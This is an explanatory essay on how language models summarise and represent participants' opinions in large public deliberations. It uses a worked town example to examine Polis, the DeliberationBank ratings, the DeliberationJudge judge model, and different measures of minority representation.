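# Representing participants' opinions in large group deliberations with language models

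## Why large deliberations need summaries, and what language models do with the opinions

A deliberation is an organised discussion of a public question in which people give one another reasons before anyone decides. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) distinguishes it from adding up preferences, as a poll does, because participants reflect, justify their positions to one another, and some of them change their minds. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly, where typically 50 to 200 residents meet to hear evidence and draft recommendations. In a public consultation, a government asks a question and anyone may reply, but most of those who do never meet. When either kind grows large, the organisers end up with thousands of texts in which participants explain their positions in their own words.

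Someone has to read the opinions that a large deliberation collects. France's 2019 national consultation, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million submissions through its online platform, according to *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of a 2026 OECD report. The chapter estimates that in the United Kingdom, a consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months, or about 400 responses per analyst per month. The British government runs some 600 consultations a year. Participants need summaries too, since nobody can answer the arguments of 30,000 other people without a shorter account of them.

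The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic processes face a trilemma. They should include as many people as possible, count them equally and have them think the question through, but pursuing any two of these goals tends to undermine the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the standard examples in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* A mass vote gives up deliberation, an open online forum gives up equality because organised interests crowd in, and a structured assembly gives up mass participation. Enríquez and colleagues describe the resulting choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many".

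Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. They attract interest here because they can summarize thousands of opinions cheaply. A faithful summary lets a large group learn what its members think, though it doesn't by itself make anyone reflect or change their mind.

### What a short text leaves out

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to close the high street to cars. Sixty support the closure because they want cleaner air. Twenty-five oppose it because shops would lose trade. Ten accept it only if disabled drivers keep access, and five, who work nights, want late deliveries allowed. A language model summarises the replies: "Most residents support closing the street for cleaner air; some fear lost trade."

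Both halves of the sentence are true, but it leaves out what 15 residents asked for. Their requests (an exemption for some drivers, a window for deliveries) are the ones a council could most easily build into a plan. The word "most" is also accurate whether or not the ten conditional supporters are counted as supporters, so a reader cannot tell that a plan without the exemption would lose their support.

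Better wording would help only up to a point, because the same thirteen-word sentence would be true of many different towns, including one where 90 residents wanted the closure or one where nobody worked nights. A longer summary fits fewer towns, but as long as it is much shorter than the replies, the writer, human or machine, has to leave out some differences between residents and decides which. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, an essay on how governments listen, applies the point to institutions, arguing that every act of compression determines what they come to know. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a test of 18 models on this task, says a summary for policy use should be informative, neutral and representative of the full range of views, including those few people hold. The models fell short on minority views.

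Some of the loss can happen before any summary exists. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that institutions have their own writing conventions, and that readers inside an institution may disregard a contribution that breaks them. A night worker who tells a story about a missed delivery instead of arguing for an exemption runs that risk whether the reader is a human analyst or a model.

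### From Polis to language models

One earlier approach was to count votes on short statements and leave the interpretation of free text to people. In Polis, an open-source web tool from 2012, participants can submit statements, each ideally expressing a single position. They then vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time.

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Principal components analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm then divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.

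To find common ground, Polis multiplies the estimated agreement of the groups. For a statement s and groups 1, 2 and so on,

C(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × …, where P(g, s) = (1 + agree votes in group g) / (2 + all votes in group g).

Multiplying gives small groups more weight than a head count would. Suppose one group has 80 members, another has 20, and everyone votes. A statement that 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 agree with has 76 per cent support overall but scores only 0.20. A statement that 48 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 agree with has 60 per cent support but scores 0.35, so Polis ranks it higher. But this protects only the groups that the clustering finds. With at most five groups on a flat map, the five night workers could easily be placed in a larger group and have no separate factor in the product.

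Taiwan used Polis to deliberate on the regulation of Uber and Airbnb, among other questions, and more than 18,000 people used it in a Finnish national consultation in 2024. Polis's automatic report stays close to the raw votes. The bottleneck was turning that report into something a mayor could read, which took an expert dozens of hours.

Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tried giving that work to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic wrote the paper with the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis. The data came from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where about 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part in a 2018 conversation about what should change in the area.

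In the first trials, Claude summarised batches of comments and then merged the results, because models at the time could take in only a few thousand words at once. The summaries agreed with the researchers' manual analysis but were vague. For example, Claude wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without making clear which side the group was on. A newer version of Claude could take in all the comments at once, along with each group's votes, and its summaries were more specific. It wrote that one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue, while the other leaned towards harsher sentences for drug users. Small and colleagues called this a marked improvement. It is weak evidence that summarising in one pass works better than in batches, because the model, the prompt and the amount of data all changed at the same time, and no resident rated either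 version.

The 2023 paper gives equal attention to the risks. Models can invent details while summarising, and automatic checks for such errors do not always agree with human judgement. Political leanings from the training data may also bias what a model picks out. When the researchers had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements, its votes resembled those of the more progressive group significantly more than those of the other group. To address these problems, they proposed showing summaries to participants for correction and having a model score how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can quickly see which comments it represents worst.

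Small and colleagues also had a model predict how a participant would vote on a new statement, given that person's earlier votes. Its probabilities matched the actual rates of agreement almost perfectly. Such predictions could fill in missing votes, which may make up over 90 per cent of the vote table in a large conversation. Organisers might also be tempted to use the predictions in place of participants, which the researchers said would be "catastrophic". They note that even if the predictions are accurate on average, they may be systematically wrong for participants whose views do not follow the usual ideological patterns.

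Three years later, governments use such tools, though mostly in pilots or one-off projects. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which includes the chapter on tools, reviews 50 cases from 22 countries. Bertelsmann Stiftung, the German foundation that collaborated on the review, published a short version under the same title (2026). In its counts, the most common use is "sense-making", which covers sorting, clustering and summarising what citizens write, with 15 cases, compared with 9 for chatbot assistance and 8 for translation. The cases come from desk research, and the OECD warns against generalising from them.

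The gains they report are mostly in time and money. The consultation team in Cambridge, England, estimated that an AI tool had halved the time it needed to analyse residents' comments. The British government's tool, Consult, could save an estimated £20 million and 75,000 hours a year if every consultation used it. The results on content are more mixed. In a 2025 test on replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and helped to reduce reviewers' bias, but did poorly at identifying missing themes. The night workers' opinions could be lost this way, because an analyst can confirm that every theme on a list is real without noticing that deliveries are not on it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung brief lists distorted summaries and silenced minority views among the risks.

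### Four outputs and two ways of processing

A summary is only one of the things that a language model can make out of a set of opinions. For the high street, the four main outputs might look like this:

| Output | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A text that reports what participants said, including their disagreements | "Most residents support closing the street for cleaner air; some fear lost trade." |
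| Slate | A small set of statements that represent a large group between them | "Close the street, the air is bad." "Keep it open, shops need the trade." "Close it, but keep access for disabled drivers." |
| Group statement | A single text that the whole group should be able to endorse | "We want cleaner air on the high street, and any change should protect access and trade." |
| Delegate | A model that writes, ranks or votes in place of one participant | A model with one night worker's reply as its guide votes against a plan that bans late deliveries. |

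Generative social choice, which combines language models with voting theory, produces slates, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes group statements. The OECD treats delegates of the kind in the table, which citizens would own and configure to voice their preferences, as a future possibility. A council needs to know which kind of output it is reading. The group statement above contains no disagreement because its purpose is to find words that everyone can accept, and a councillor who mistook it for a summary would conclude that nobody opposes the closure.

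All four outputs require a model to process many opinions. The simplest method is to put them all into one prompt. The context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, used to limit this method, but Tessler and colleagues estimate that the largest windows grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Checking the result is now the harder problem, because a person cannot easily tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions rests partly on opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues also warn that statements a model writes to win wide endorsement in such a large group may be short and bland.

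The alternative is to work in stages. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. A model looks for common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants can inspect the statements at every level, starting with their own table, where there are only ten opinions to compare. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) divides the work by content instead. A model first summarises each speech, then separately summarises all the positions, issues, arguments and proposals, and finally combines these summaries into an account of the debate.

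Staging can help or hurt a small group. If the town's 100 residents are seated at random at ten tables of ten, there is about a 93 per cent chance that no table will have more than two of the five night workers. A night worker alone at a table is one voice in ten, which is harder to overlook than five in a hundred. But if the table's text omits her request, the later stages cannot restore it, because they use only the texts from the stage before. A single prompt would contain all five requests, so the model could detect that they match. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests of the staged method in real settings.

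### Five senses of representing a participant

Whether any of these texts represents a given resident depends on what "represent" means. Researchers and organisers use the word in at least five senses:

- Recognition: the participant reads the text and finds their own opinion in it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* calls this representativeness and defines it as the degree to which a summary captures the meaning of an individual opinion.
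- Coverage: every distinct viewpoint appears somewhere in the text, however few people hold it.
- Proportion: each group gets space, or places on a slate, according to its size.
- Endorsement: the participant agrees with the text.
- Authorisation: the participant has agreed to let the text or the model stand for them, and can correct it.

A text can include a participant's opinion without getting their endorsement, and the reverse is also possible. A shopkeeper who opposes closing the high street can recognise her view in "some fear lost trade" and still reject any text that recommends the closure. A disabled driver who wrote in to ask for access might readily endorse "we want cleaner air on the high street", although it doesn't mention access.

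Coverage and proportion conflict when a summary is short. The night workers' five per cent share of a 13-word summary is less than one word, so the summary must either leave them out or give them more than their share. The conflict eases at 200 words, where their share is ten words, enough for "Five night workers asked the council to allow late deliveries."

Authorisation differs from the other four because comparing the text with the replies cannot establish it. A model might describe a resident's opinion perfectly without her knowledge. Her consent is not enough either. A night worker who ticks a box allowing the council to summarise her reply by machine has authorised the process, but she can get late deliveries mentioned in the text only if someone shows her the draft and acts on her correction.

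## Does a summary reflect one person's opinion? Ratings by people and by judge models

The most direct way to find out whether a summary represents someone's opinion is to ask them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues recruited thousands of people who each wrote an opinion on a public question, read a summary of other people's opinions and answered: "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" They answered on a five-point scale, where 1 means the summary leaves out their opinion, 3 means it contains the main idea but has gaps, and 5 means it contains all the information in their opinion. This rating is the study's measure of representativeness. Each rating applies to one opinion and one summary, so the same summary can get a 5 from one person and a 1 from another.

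The same people also rated summaries for informativeness (how much useful information they give), neutrality (whether they present the issue in a balanced way) and policy approval (whether the rater would accept policymakers using them for decisions). Suppose the town's council receives this summary: "Sixty of 100 residents support the closure for cleaner air, 25 oppose it because shops would lose trade, and ten accept it if disabled drivers keep access." It is informative and neutral, and most residents would probably approve of its use. But a night worker who asked for late deliveries would have to rate its representativeness at 1. She could give a 5 to "People who work nights need late deliveries, and the council would be foolish to refuse them", even though it takes a side and leaves out 95 of the 100 replies.

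Neutrality and representation may even conflict. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well eight language models' answers to contested questions represented their perspectives. An earlier study had measured the perceived political slant of seven of these models. Comparing the two sets of results showed that models that represented more viewpoints tended to look less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Seven models are too few to rule out chance, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a single centrist answer can look neutral because it omits the views of small groups.

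People's ratings may not measure representation alone, because readers may also give a text a lower rating when its content surprises or annoys them. In an experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to chatbots that played a member of their own political side or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. They rated a chatbot as a more accurate representative of its group when its stance matched what they expected of that group. Some of the low ratings may have been correct, since a partisan who disagrees with their party represents it poorly. But a similar tendency could lead a shopkeeper to give a low rating to a summary that correctly reports her fear of losing trade, because it gives the other side more space than she expected.

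### How people rated 750 summaries

Zhu and colleagues built their dataset, DeliberationBank, in three stages. They began with ten questions. Five had two opposing sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI has changed people's lives. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, and nobody answered more than one question. In the second stage, five language models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) summarised samples of these opinions. Each model wrote three summaries at each of several sample sizes, starting at ten opinions, for a total of 750 summaries, or 75 per question.

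In the third stage, the researchers recruited 4,500 new people, six for each summary. Each person wrote an opinion, rated one summary, and then compared it with a second summary on the same question. Participants chose one of five answers for each quality. For representativeness, the answers ranged from "A is much more representative" to "B is much more representative." The researchers arranged the 75 summaries for each question in a random circle and paired each one with the six that followed it, so every summary appeared in the same number of comparisons. They discarded responses from people who finished implausibly fast.

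None of these 4,500 people had written any of the opinions that the models summarised, so a summary could leave out a rater's opinion and still be faithful. Suppose a model summarises ten of the town's 100 replies, chosen at random. There is a 58 per cent chance that none of the ten comes from a night worker. A night worker outside the sample who answers "not represented" is right about her own opinion, but the summary may still describe the ten replies perfectly. Conversely, a supporter of cleaner air will find her view in almost any summary of the town, including one that misreports several of the people whose replies it summarises.

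So the human ratings measure how well a summary of some Americans' opinions matches another American's opinion. This would be useful to a council that wants to know whether a summary also fits residents who never replied. But it is only indirect evidence of how well a summary represents the participants, whose voice the paper's title refers to.

The mismatch matters less for training a judge model, which was the main purpose of the ratings. A judge has to learn how people with a given opinion rate a given summary, and neither text shows whether the opinion was among the summariser's inputs. This reasoning holds if participants and outsiders rate alike, but they might not. Someone who sent the council a request and finds no trace of it in the summary may rate more harshly than a paid rater who wrote an opinion five minutes earlier. This would be simple to test by sending each summary back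 to the people whose opinions went into it.

### Training a model to predict the ratings

Researchers want a judge model because people cannot rate enough pairs of opinions and summaries. To compare 18 summarising models, Zhu and colleagues had each one summarise samples of opinions in 11 sizes on all ten questions, three times each, and scored every summary against every opinion in its sample. This produced about 700,000 pairs, while the human raters had supplied 4,500 ratings. Most general language models took more than eight seconds per pair, so scoring all the pairs one at a time would take one of these models over two months. DeliberationJudge, the small model that the researchers trained for this task, takes about 0.03 seconds per pair, or about six hours in all.

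DeliberationJudge is built on DeBERTa, a language model that converts text into numbers and does not generate text. It takes a single string containing the question, one person's opinion and one summary, and outputs four scores between 0 and 1, one for each quality. The input does not include who the person is or how she has rated other summaries.

Before training, the researchers had to put ratings and comparisons on one scale. They kept the ratings at 1 to 5, spread the five possible answers to a comparison evenly from −1 to 7, and then converted every value y to

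(y + 1) / 8.

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, while the most extreme comparisons become 0 and 1. The 18 models' published averages, 0.55 to 0.62, correspond to 3.4 to 4.0 on the original five-point scale, but are easy to misread as mediocre marks out of 1.

The comparisons fit this scale less well. DeliberationJudge scores one summary at a time, so its input does not include the summary that the rater compared it with. Taken literally, the rule gives the same value to a summary slightly better than a very bad one and to a summary slightly better than an excellent one. This would add noise to the training data and the test data, where half of the examples are the second summaries from the comparisons.

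During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the model to shrink the error e, the difference between the predicted score and the human value. Zhu and colleagues measure its size with the Huber loss, which they average over the four qualities and all the training examples:

loss(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ δ, and δ(|e| − ½δ) if |e| > δ.

If a night worker's rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and the model predicts 0.5, the loss is ½ × 0.25², or about 0.03. When the error exceeds the threshold δ, the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically, which should stop a few careless raters from dominating the training. But the researchers set δ to 1, and two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so this protection never takes effect and the training minimises the squared error.

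A judge model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the mean rating that people with similar opinions give to similar summaries. If two night workers write nearly identical replies, the judge will give both nearly the same score. But one may be content with a passing mention while the other wants the council to see her reasons, and then the score will be wrong for at least one of them.

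### How closely judge models agree with people

Zhu and colleagues trained DeliberationJudge on the answers of 3,600 raters and tested the judges on those of the other 900. General language models received the same instructions as the human raters. Without examples, none of them reached a correlation of 0.4 with people's answers on any quality. In the rating task, they did best on representativeness and policy approval, with correlations of about 0.30 to 0.35. Averaged over the qualities, the correlation was about 0.48 for DeliberationJudge and about 0.20 for the runner-up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

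With five rated examples in the prompt, GPT-5 came closer to DeliberationJudge on representativeness, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.50. The table gives rank correlations, which compare how people and a judge order the items rather than their exact scores, and are slightly lower.

| Judge and test questions | Representativeness | Informativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
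| GPT-5 with five examples, original ten | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| DeliberationJudge, original ten | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| DeliberationJudge, two new questions | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on the same ratings, original ten | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 trained on the same ratings, two new questions | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

A rank correlation of 0.47 is modest, though better than it may look. If two raters differ in how well represented they feel, the judge orders them correctly about two times in three. At a correlation of 0.20, the judge is right about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

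The new questions were whether schools should ban mobile phones during school hours and how workplaces should adapt to flexible working. For each, the researchers collected 100 new opinions for the summaries and recruited 100 new raters. With so few raters, 0.20 probably reflects a real relationship, but 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the original test set. They divided the data at random by rater, not by summary. Six people rated each summary, so almost every summary in the test set also appears in the training set with someone else's rating. (The chance that all five other raters also landed in the test set is about 1 in 3,000.) DeliberationJudge could therefore do well on the original questions partly by learning which summaries people liked. This shortcut should help most with informativeness, which depends mainly on the summary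 rather than the reader's opinion, and agreement on informativeness fell furthest. Testing the judge on new summaries of the original questions would show how much the shortcut contributed.

The ten questions don't include one about the high street, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for the town's council. It is unclear whether DeliberationJudge would even beat a general model there, since general models had no special training on the ten questions and their performance should therefore drop less on a new one. DeliberationJudge's success on the original questions also seems to depend on details of the training, since a larger version of DeBERTa trained on the same ratings reached only 0.16 on representativeness.

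Even a perfect judge could not reach 1, because the ratings contain noise. A person who chooses 3 today might choose 4 tomorrow for no particular reason. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the highest correlation that any model can reach with a set of ratings:

cap = √(variance of a perfect predictor's scores / variance of the average ratings).

The perfect predictor gives each item the average rating it would get without noise. The cap can be low when each item has only one rating. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people judged how safe a place looked in an image, the cap was 0.37 with one rating per image and 0.78 with ten. The ratings in DeliberationBank must be less noisy than those, since DeliberationJudge reached 0.50 with one rating per pair. How much less noisy is unknown, so 0.50 could be close to the cap or far below it.

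Cumlin recommends at least three ratings per item to estimate the cap. Several people can rate the same image, but each DeliberationBank rater judges whether a summary reflects her own opinion, which only she can do. Recruiting more raters would therefore not help. If strangers compared her written opinion with the summary, their ratings would measure how similar the two texts look to an outsider. To measure the noise in her own judgement, researchers would have to ask her a second time.

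### Average scores and individual verdicts

When a judge's errors are random, they mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of people. A judge that is often wrong about individual residents may therefore still correctly identify which of two models writes more representative summaries. Zhu and colleagues checked this by comparing how people and DeliberationJudge ranked the five models that wrote the 750 summaries. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness, 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, and 0.60 for representativeness.

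Five models are very few for this calculation. With five, the formula for the rank correlation becomes

1 − D / 20,

where D is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks of each model. A judge that swaps the best model with the third best and gets the others right has D = 2² + 2² = 8, which gives 0.60. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 score at least that well, so a judge that ranked the models by lottery would do so about one time in six. For 0.90 the chance is one in 24. The evidence that DeliberationJudge can rank models is thus weakest for representativeness.

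Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a higher figure for a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it a person's written opinion and her ratings of other models' answers, and it predicted how well represented she would feel by one more answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's individual ratings, while averaging each person's other ratings gave 0.64. Comparing her opinion with the answer therefore added very little to knowing whether she was a generous or strict rater. DeliberationJudge is not given that information.

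Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted scores when ranking eight models by the share of viewpoints their answers represented. This figure overstates what the judge model can do alone. Each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, so most of the ranking was bound to be right. Ranking all eight models by the paper's predicted scores gives a correlation of about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the difference, since it ranks seventh by human ratings and first by Gemini's predictions. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are close together, so some differences in ranking are to be expected, but a council that relied on Gemini's predictions to choose a model would have picked one that people rated near the bottom.

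Studies of other tasks support the idea that judge models are more reliable on averages than on single items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a group of judge models rated 300 samples of language models' behaviour. The correlation between their ratings of single samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model being rated. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern among four judge models that compared summaries of articles. The judges produced broadly similar overall rankings of the summarising models, but their agreement on which of two summaries was better was only 0.29 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

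Averaging ratings doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If a judge consistently overrates one model's style or misjudges people with unusual opinions, more data only makes the wrong answer look more precise. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking judges against people, particularly for perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. The night workers' perspective could be one of these, since opinions like theirs would be rare in any training set. Zhu and colleagues used DeliberationJudge to find that minority opinions score lower than others, but the size of that gap is only right if the judge is equally accurate for both groups.

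A judge can also agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. One judge model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed closely with one another, so carelessness does not explain the low correlations. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The two groups were apparently rating different things, although they had the same instructions.

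Narayanan tested a single dataset, and the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, could revise their ratings after seeing their colleagues' ratings, so it is unclear why the two groups differed. Paid raters and participants in a deliberation may well agree more closely than these two groups did. Still, given this result, agreement with paid raters cannot replace checking with participants.

Taking a majority vote among several judge models is a common remedy for unreliable single verdicts, but its benefit is limited. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined groups of 5 to 17 judge models on five tests, none about deliberation, and found that the majority was wrong on 19 to 37 per cent of items. Judge models often share training data and tendencies, so they can all make the same mistake.

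Ba and colleagues therefore estimate how risky each verdict is without knowing the right answer. They combine three warning signs: a divided vote, a judge whose confidence differs from what the other judges' answers would predict, and verdicts that change when the researchers swap the order of the options or reword the instructions. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the majority was wrong 34 per cent of the time overall, but 20 per cent of the time in the half of the items with the lowest estimated risk. An organiser could use these estimates to decide which cases to pass to a person, though if that half went unchecked, one in five of its verdicts would still be wrong.

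A judge's score for a particular resident is at most a reason to look again. Small and colleagues proposed using such scores to guide a human editor. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the editor checks the tenth of residents with the lowest scores, a rank correlation of 0.47, as on the original ten questions, would let her find about 32 per cent of the tenth whom the draft represents worst. With a correlation of 0.20, as on the two new questions, she would find about 18 per cent. She would find 10 per cent by picking replies at random.

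## Who counts as a minority, and how much less of their opinion reaches the summary

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 language models, and found that the summaries scored lower for minority opinions than for others. What a council can learn from this result depends on who counts as a minority and whether DeliberationJudge scores unusual texts as accurately as common ones.

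### What the 18 models scored

Averaged over the four qualities, the models' scores ranged from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. The difference is about 0.6 points on the raters' five-point scale. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came within 0.008 of GPT-5-Mini. The published margins of error are about ±0.004 for most models, but they cover only chance variation between samples, not the judge's mistakes, so the order of the top models means little.

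Larger models tended to score higher, with exceptions. In the Qwen3 family, the version with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.583, and the one with 14 billion scored 0.584. The overall score is a poor measure of representativeness, which makes up only a quarter of it. Qwen3-32B finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 mainly because the judge rated its summaries as more neutral.

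The scores measure what models do by default. Zhu and colleagues asked for "an overall summary of the comments" that used percentages instead of head counts. They did not specify a length or ask the models to include rare opinions.

Scores rose as the number of input opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then stayed flat up to 300. Zhu and colleagues scored each summary against the opinions that went into it, so the flat scores mean that a summary of 300 opinions fits the people who gave them about as well as a summary of 100 does. They conclude that the models fail to make use of larger inputs, but this result isn't obviously a failure.

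The rise is harder to explain, because a summary of ten opinions has room for all ten. More material may make a summary more informative, which would raise the overall score. Or the judge may give broad summaries higher scores because it learned from outside raters, who are more likely to find their views in a summary of 100 opinions than in a summary of ten.

If a council summarised a random 100 of its 30,000 replies, there would be about a nine in ten chance that the sample included nobody from a group of 30 people with a shared concern. The average score would not show this loss, so the plateau does not justify summarising only a small sample.

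Scores also varied by question. They were above average for real-name registration on social media and for tipping, where opinions were more concentrated, and lower for the rise of internet influencers, where opinions were scattered. Eleven of the 18 models did better on questions with two opposing sides than on open ones. Eighteen coin tosses would give 11 or more heads about one time in four, so this is weak evidence that the type of question matters. The ten residents who would accept a high street closure with an exemption gave an answer that fits neither side of what looks like a two-sided question.

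None of the 18 models is newer than 2025. No re-run of the benchmark with later models seems to have been published, but two studies from 2026 tested later models on related tasks. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what food shops must stock. All four told support from opposition with average accuracies of 93 to 96 per cent. They differed far more in how they sorted the arguments. GPT-5.4 found 237 themes on average, and Mistral Medium 137.

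The overlap between two models' lists of themes averaged only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for the same model given differently worded instructions. Some of the mismatch is due to vocabulary, since "disabled access" and "accessibility" count as different themes. But a model that scores well at recognising support and opposition may still fail to list a request for late deliveries as a theme. In a follow-up with 40 of the comments, a human annotator revised her labels after seeing the models' labels, and often came up with a framing that none of the models had produced.

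The other study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Raters who did not know which was which ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. They rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful to their sources, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found that those of GPT-5.4 and Claude read more smoothly. The source texts were not opinions from a deliberation, so the results do not show what happens to minority views. They do suggest that models in early 2026 still lost content, and that fluent writing can make the loss harder to notice.

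### Three ways to pick out a minority

Zhu and colleagues studied minorities using two of their ten questions: whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI has changed people's lives. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each question and identified minorities in two ways.

The first method was to ask each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Those who answered "yes" formed the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" formed the comparison group. Participants may be wrong about what most people think. For example, a resident who wants the high street closed, but whose friends all keep shops, might think she is nearly alone when 60 of 100 residents agree with her.

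The second way was to look for opinions with unusual content. A language model converted each opinion into a list of 384 numbers, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Zhu and colleagues then calculated the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the space around a text is with how crowded it is around the text's neighbours. For a text x and its k nearest neighbours y,

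reach(x, y) = the larger of the distance from x to y and the distance from y to its own k-th nearest neighbour,

density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, y) over the k neighbours),

LOF(x) = average of density(y) / density(x) over the same neighbours.

A text in an evenly crowded area has an LOF of about 1. A higher value means the text is more isolated than its neighbours. Using the larger of two distances keeps the density from rising sharply just because two texts are nearly identical.

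Zhu and colleagues set k to 20, which has a consequence for small groups. Suppose the five night workers' replies lie 0.2 apart from one another and 1.0 from the nearest other replies, which lie 0.5 apart. Each night worker's 20 nearest neighbours are the four other night workers and 16 residents from the crowd. Her density is 1, the other night workers' is also 1 and the crowd's is 2, so her LOF is

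(4 × 1 + 16 × 2) / 20 = 1.8.

In a city of 1,000 residents, 50 night workers are still five per cent of the population. If their replies lie just as close together, each night worker's 20 nearest neighbours are also night workers. Their densities are all equal, so each has an LOF of 1. The method therefore finds isolated opinions, and it can miss a small group with a common request simply because more people took part.

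Before calculating the LOF, Zhu and colleagues divided the tariff opinions into positive, negative and neutral, and the opinions on AI into eight topics. Within each group, they counted the tenth of opinions with the highest LOF as the minority. This method identifies people who share a position with others but hold it for unusual reasons. However, about nine in ten supporters of the less popular side count as non-minority, and every question has a minority of about ten per cent, even if none of the opinions are unusual.

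A third definition of a minority is the people who hold the less common stance, which is probably what most people mean by the word in politics. Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that summaries under-represent minority stances, but they used stances only to group the tariff opinions and do not report whether the summaries represented one side less well than the other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, did compare sides. They label each text, for example as supporting or opposing something, and define a label's coverage as the probability that a random text with that label backs up a random statement in the summary. Their measure of unfairness in one summary, Equal Coverage, is

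average over labels of |coverage of all texts − coverage of texts with that label|,

so 0 is perfectly fair. A second measure, Coverage Parity, keeps the sign of these differences and averages them over many summaries, which reveals whether a model regularly favours the same side. Nearly all of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, over-represented some labels.

The measured unfairness depends on how the researcher labels the participants. The town's summary, "Most residents support closing the street for cleaner air; some fear lost trade", contains two statements. Suppose each of the 60 supporters' replies backs up the first, each of the 25 opponents' replies backs up the second, and the other 15 replies back up neither. If the researcher labels those 15 as supporters, coverage is 0.40 for support and 0.50 for opposition, so the unfairness is only 0.05 and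 supporters appear to be the neglected side. If each of the four groups has its own label, the unfairness of the same summary is 0.25.

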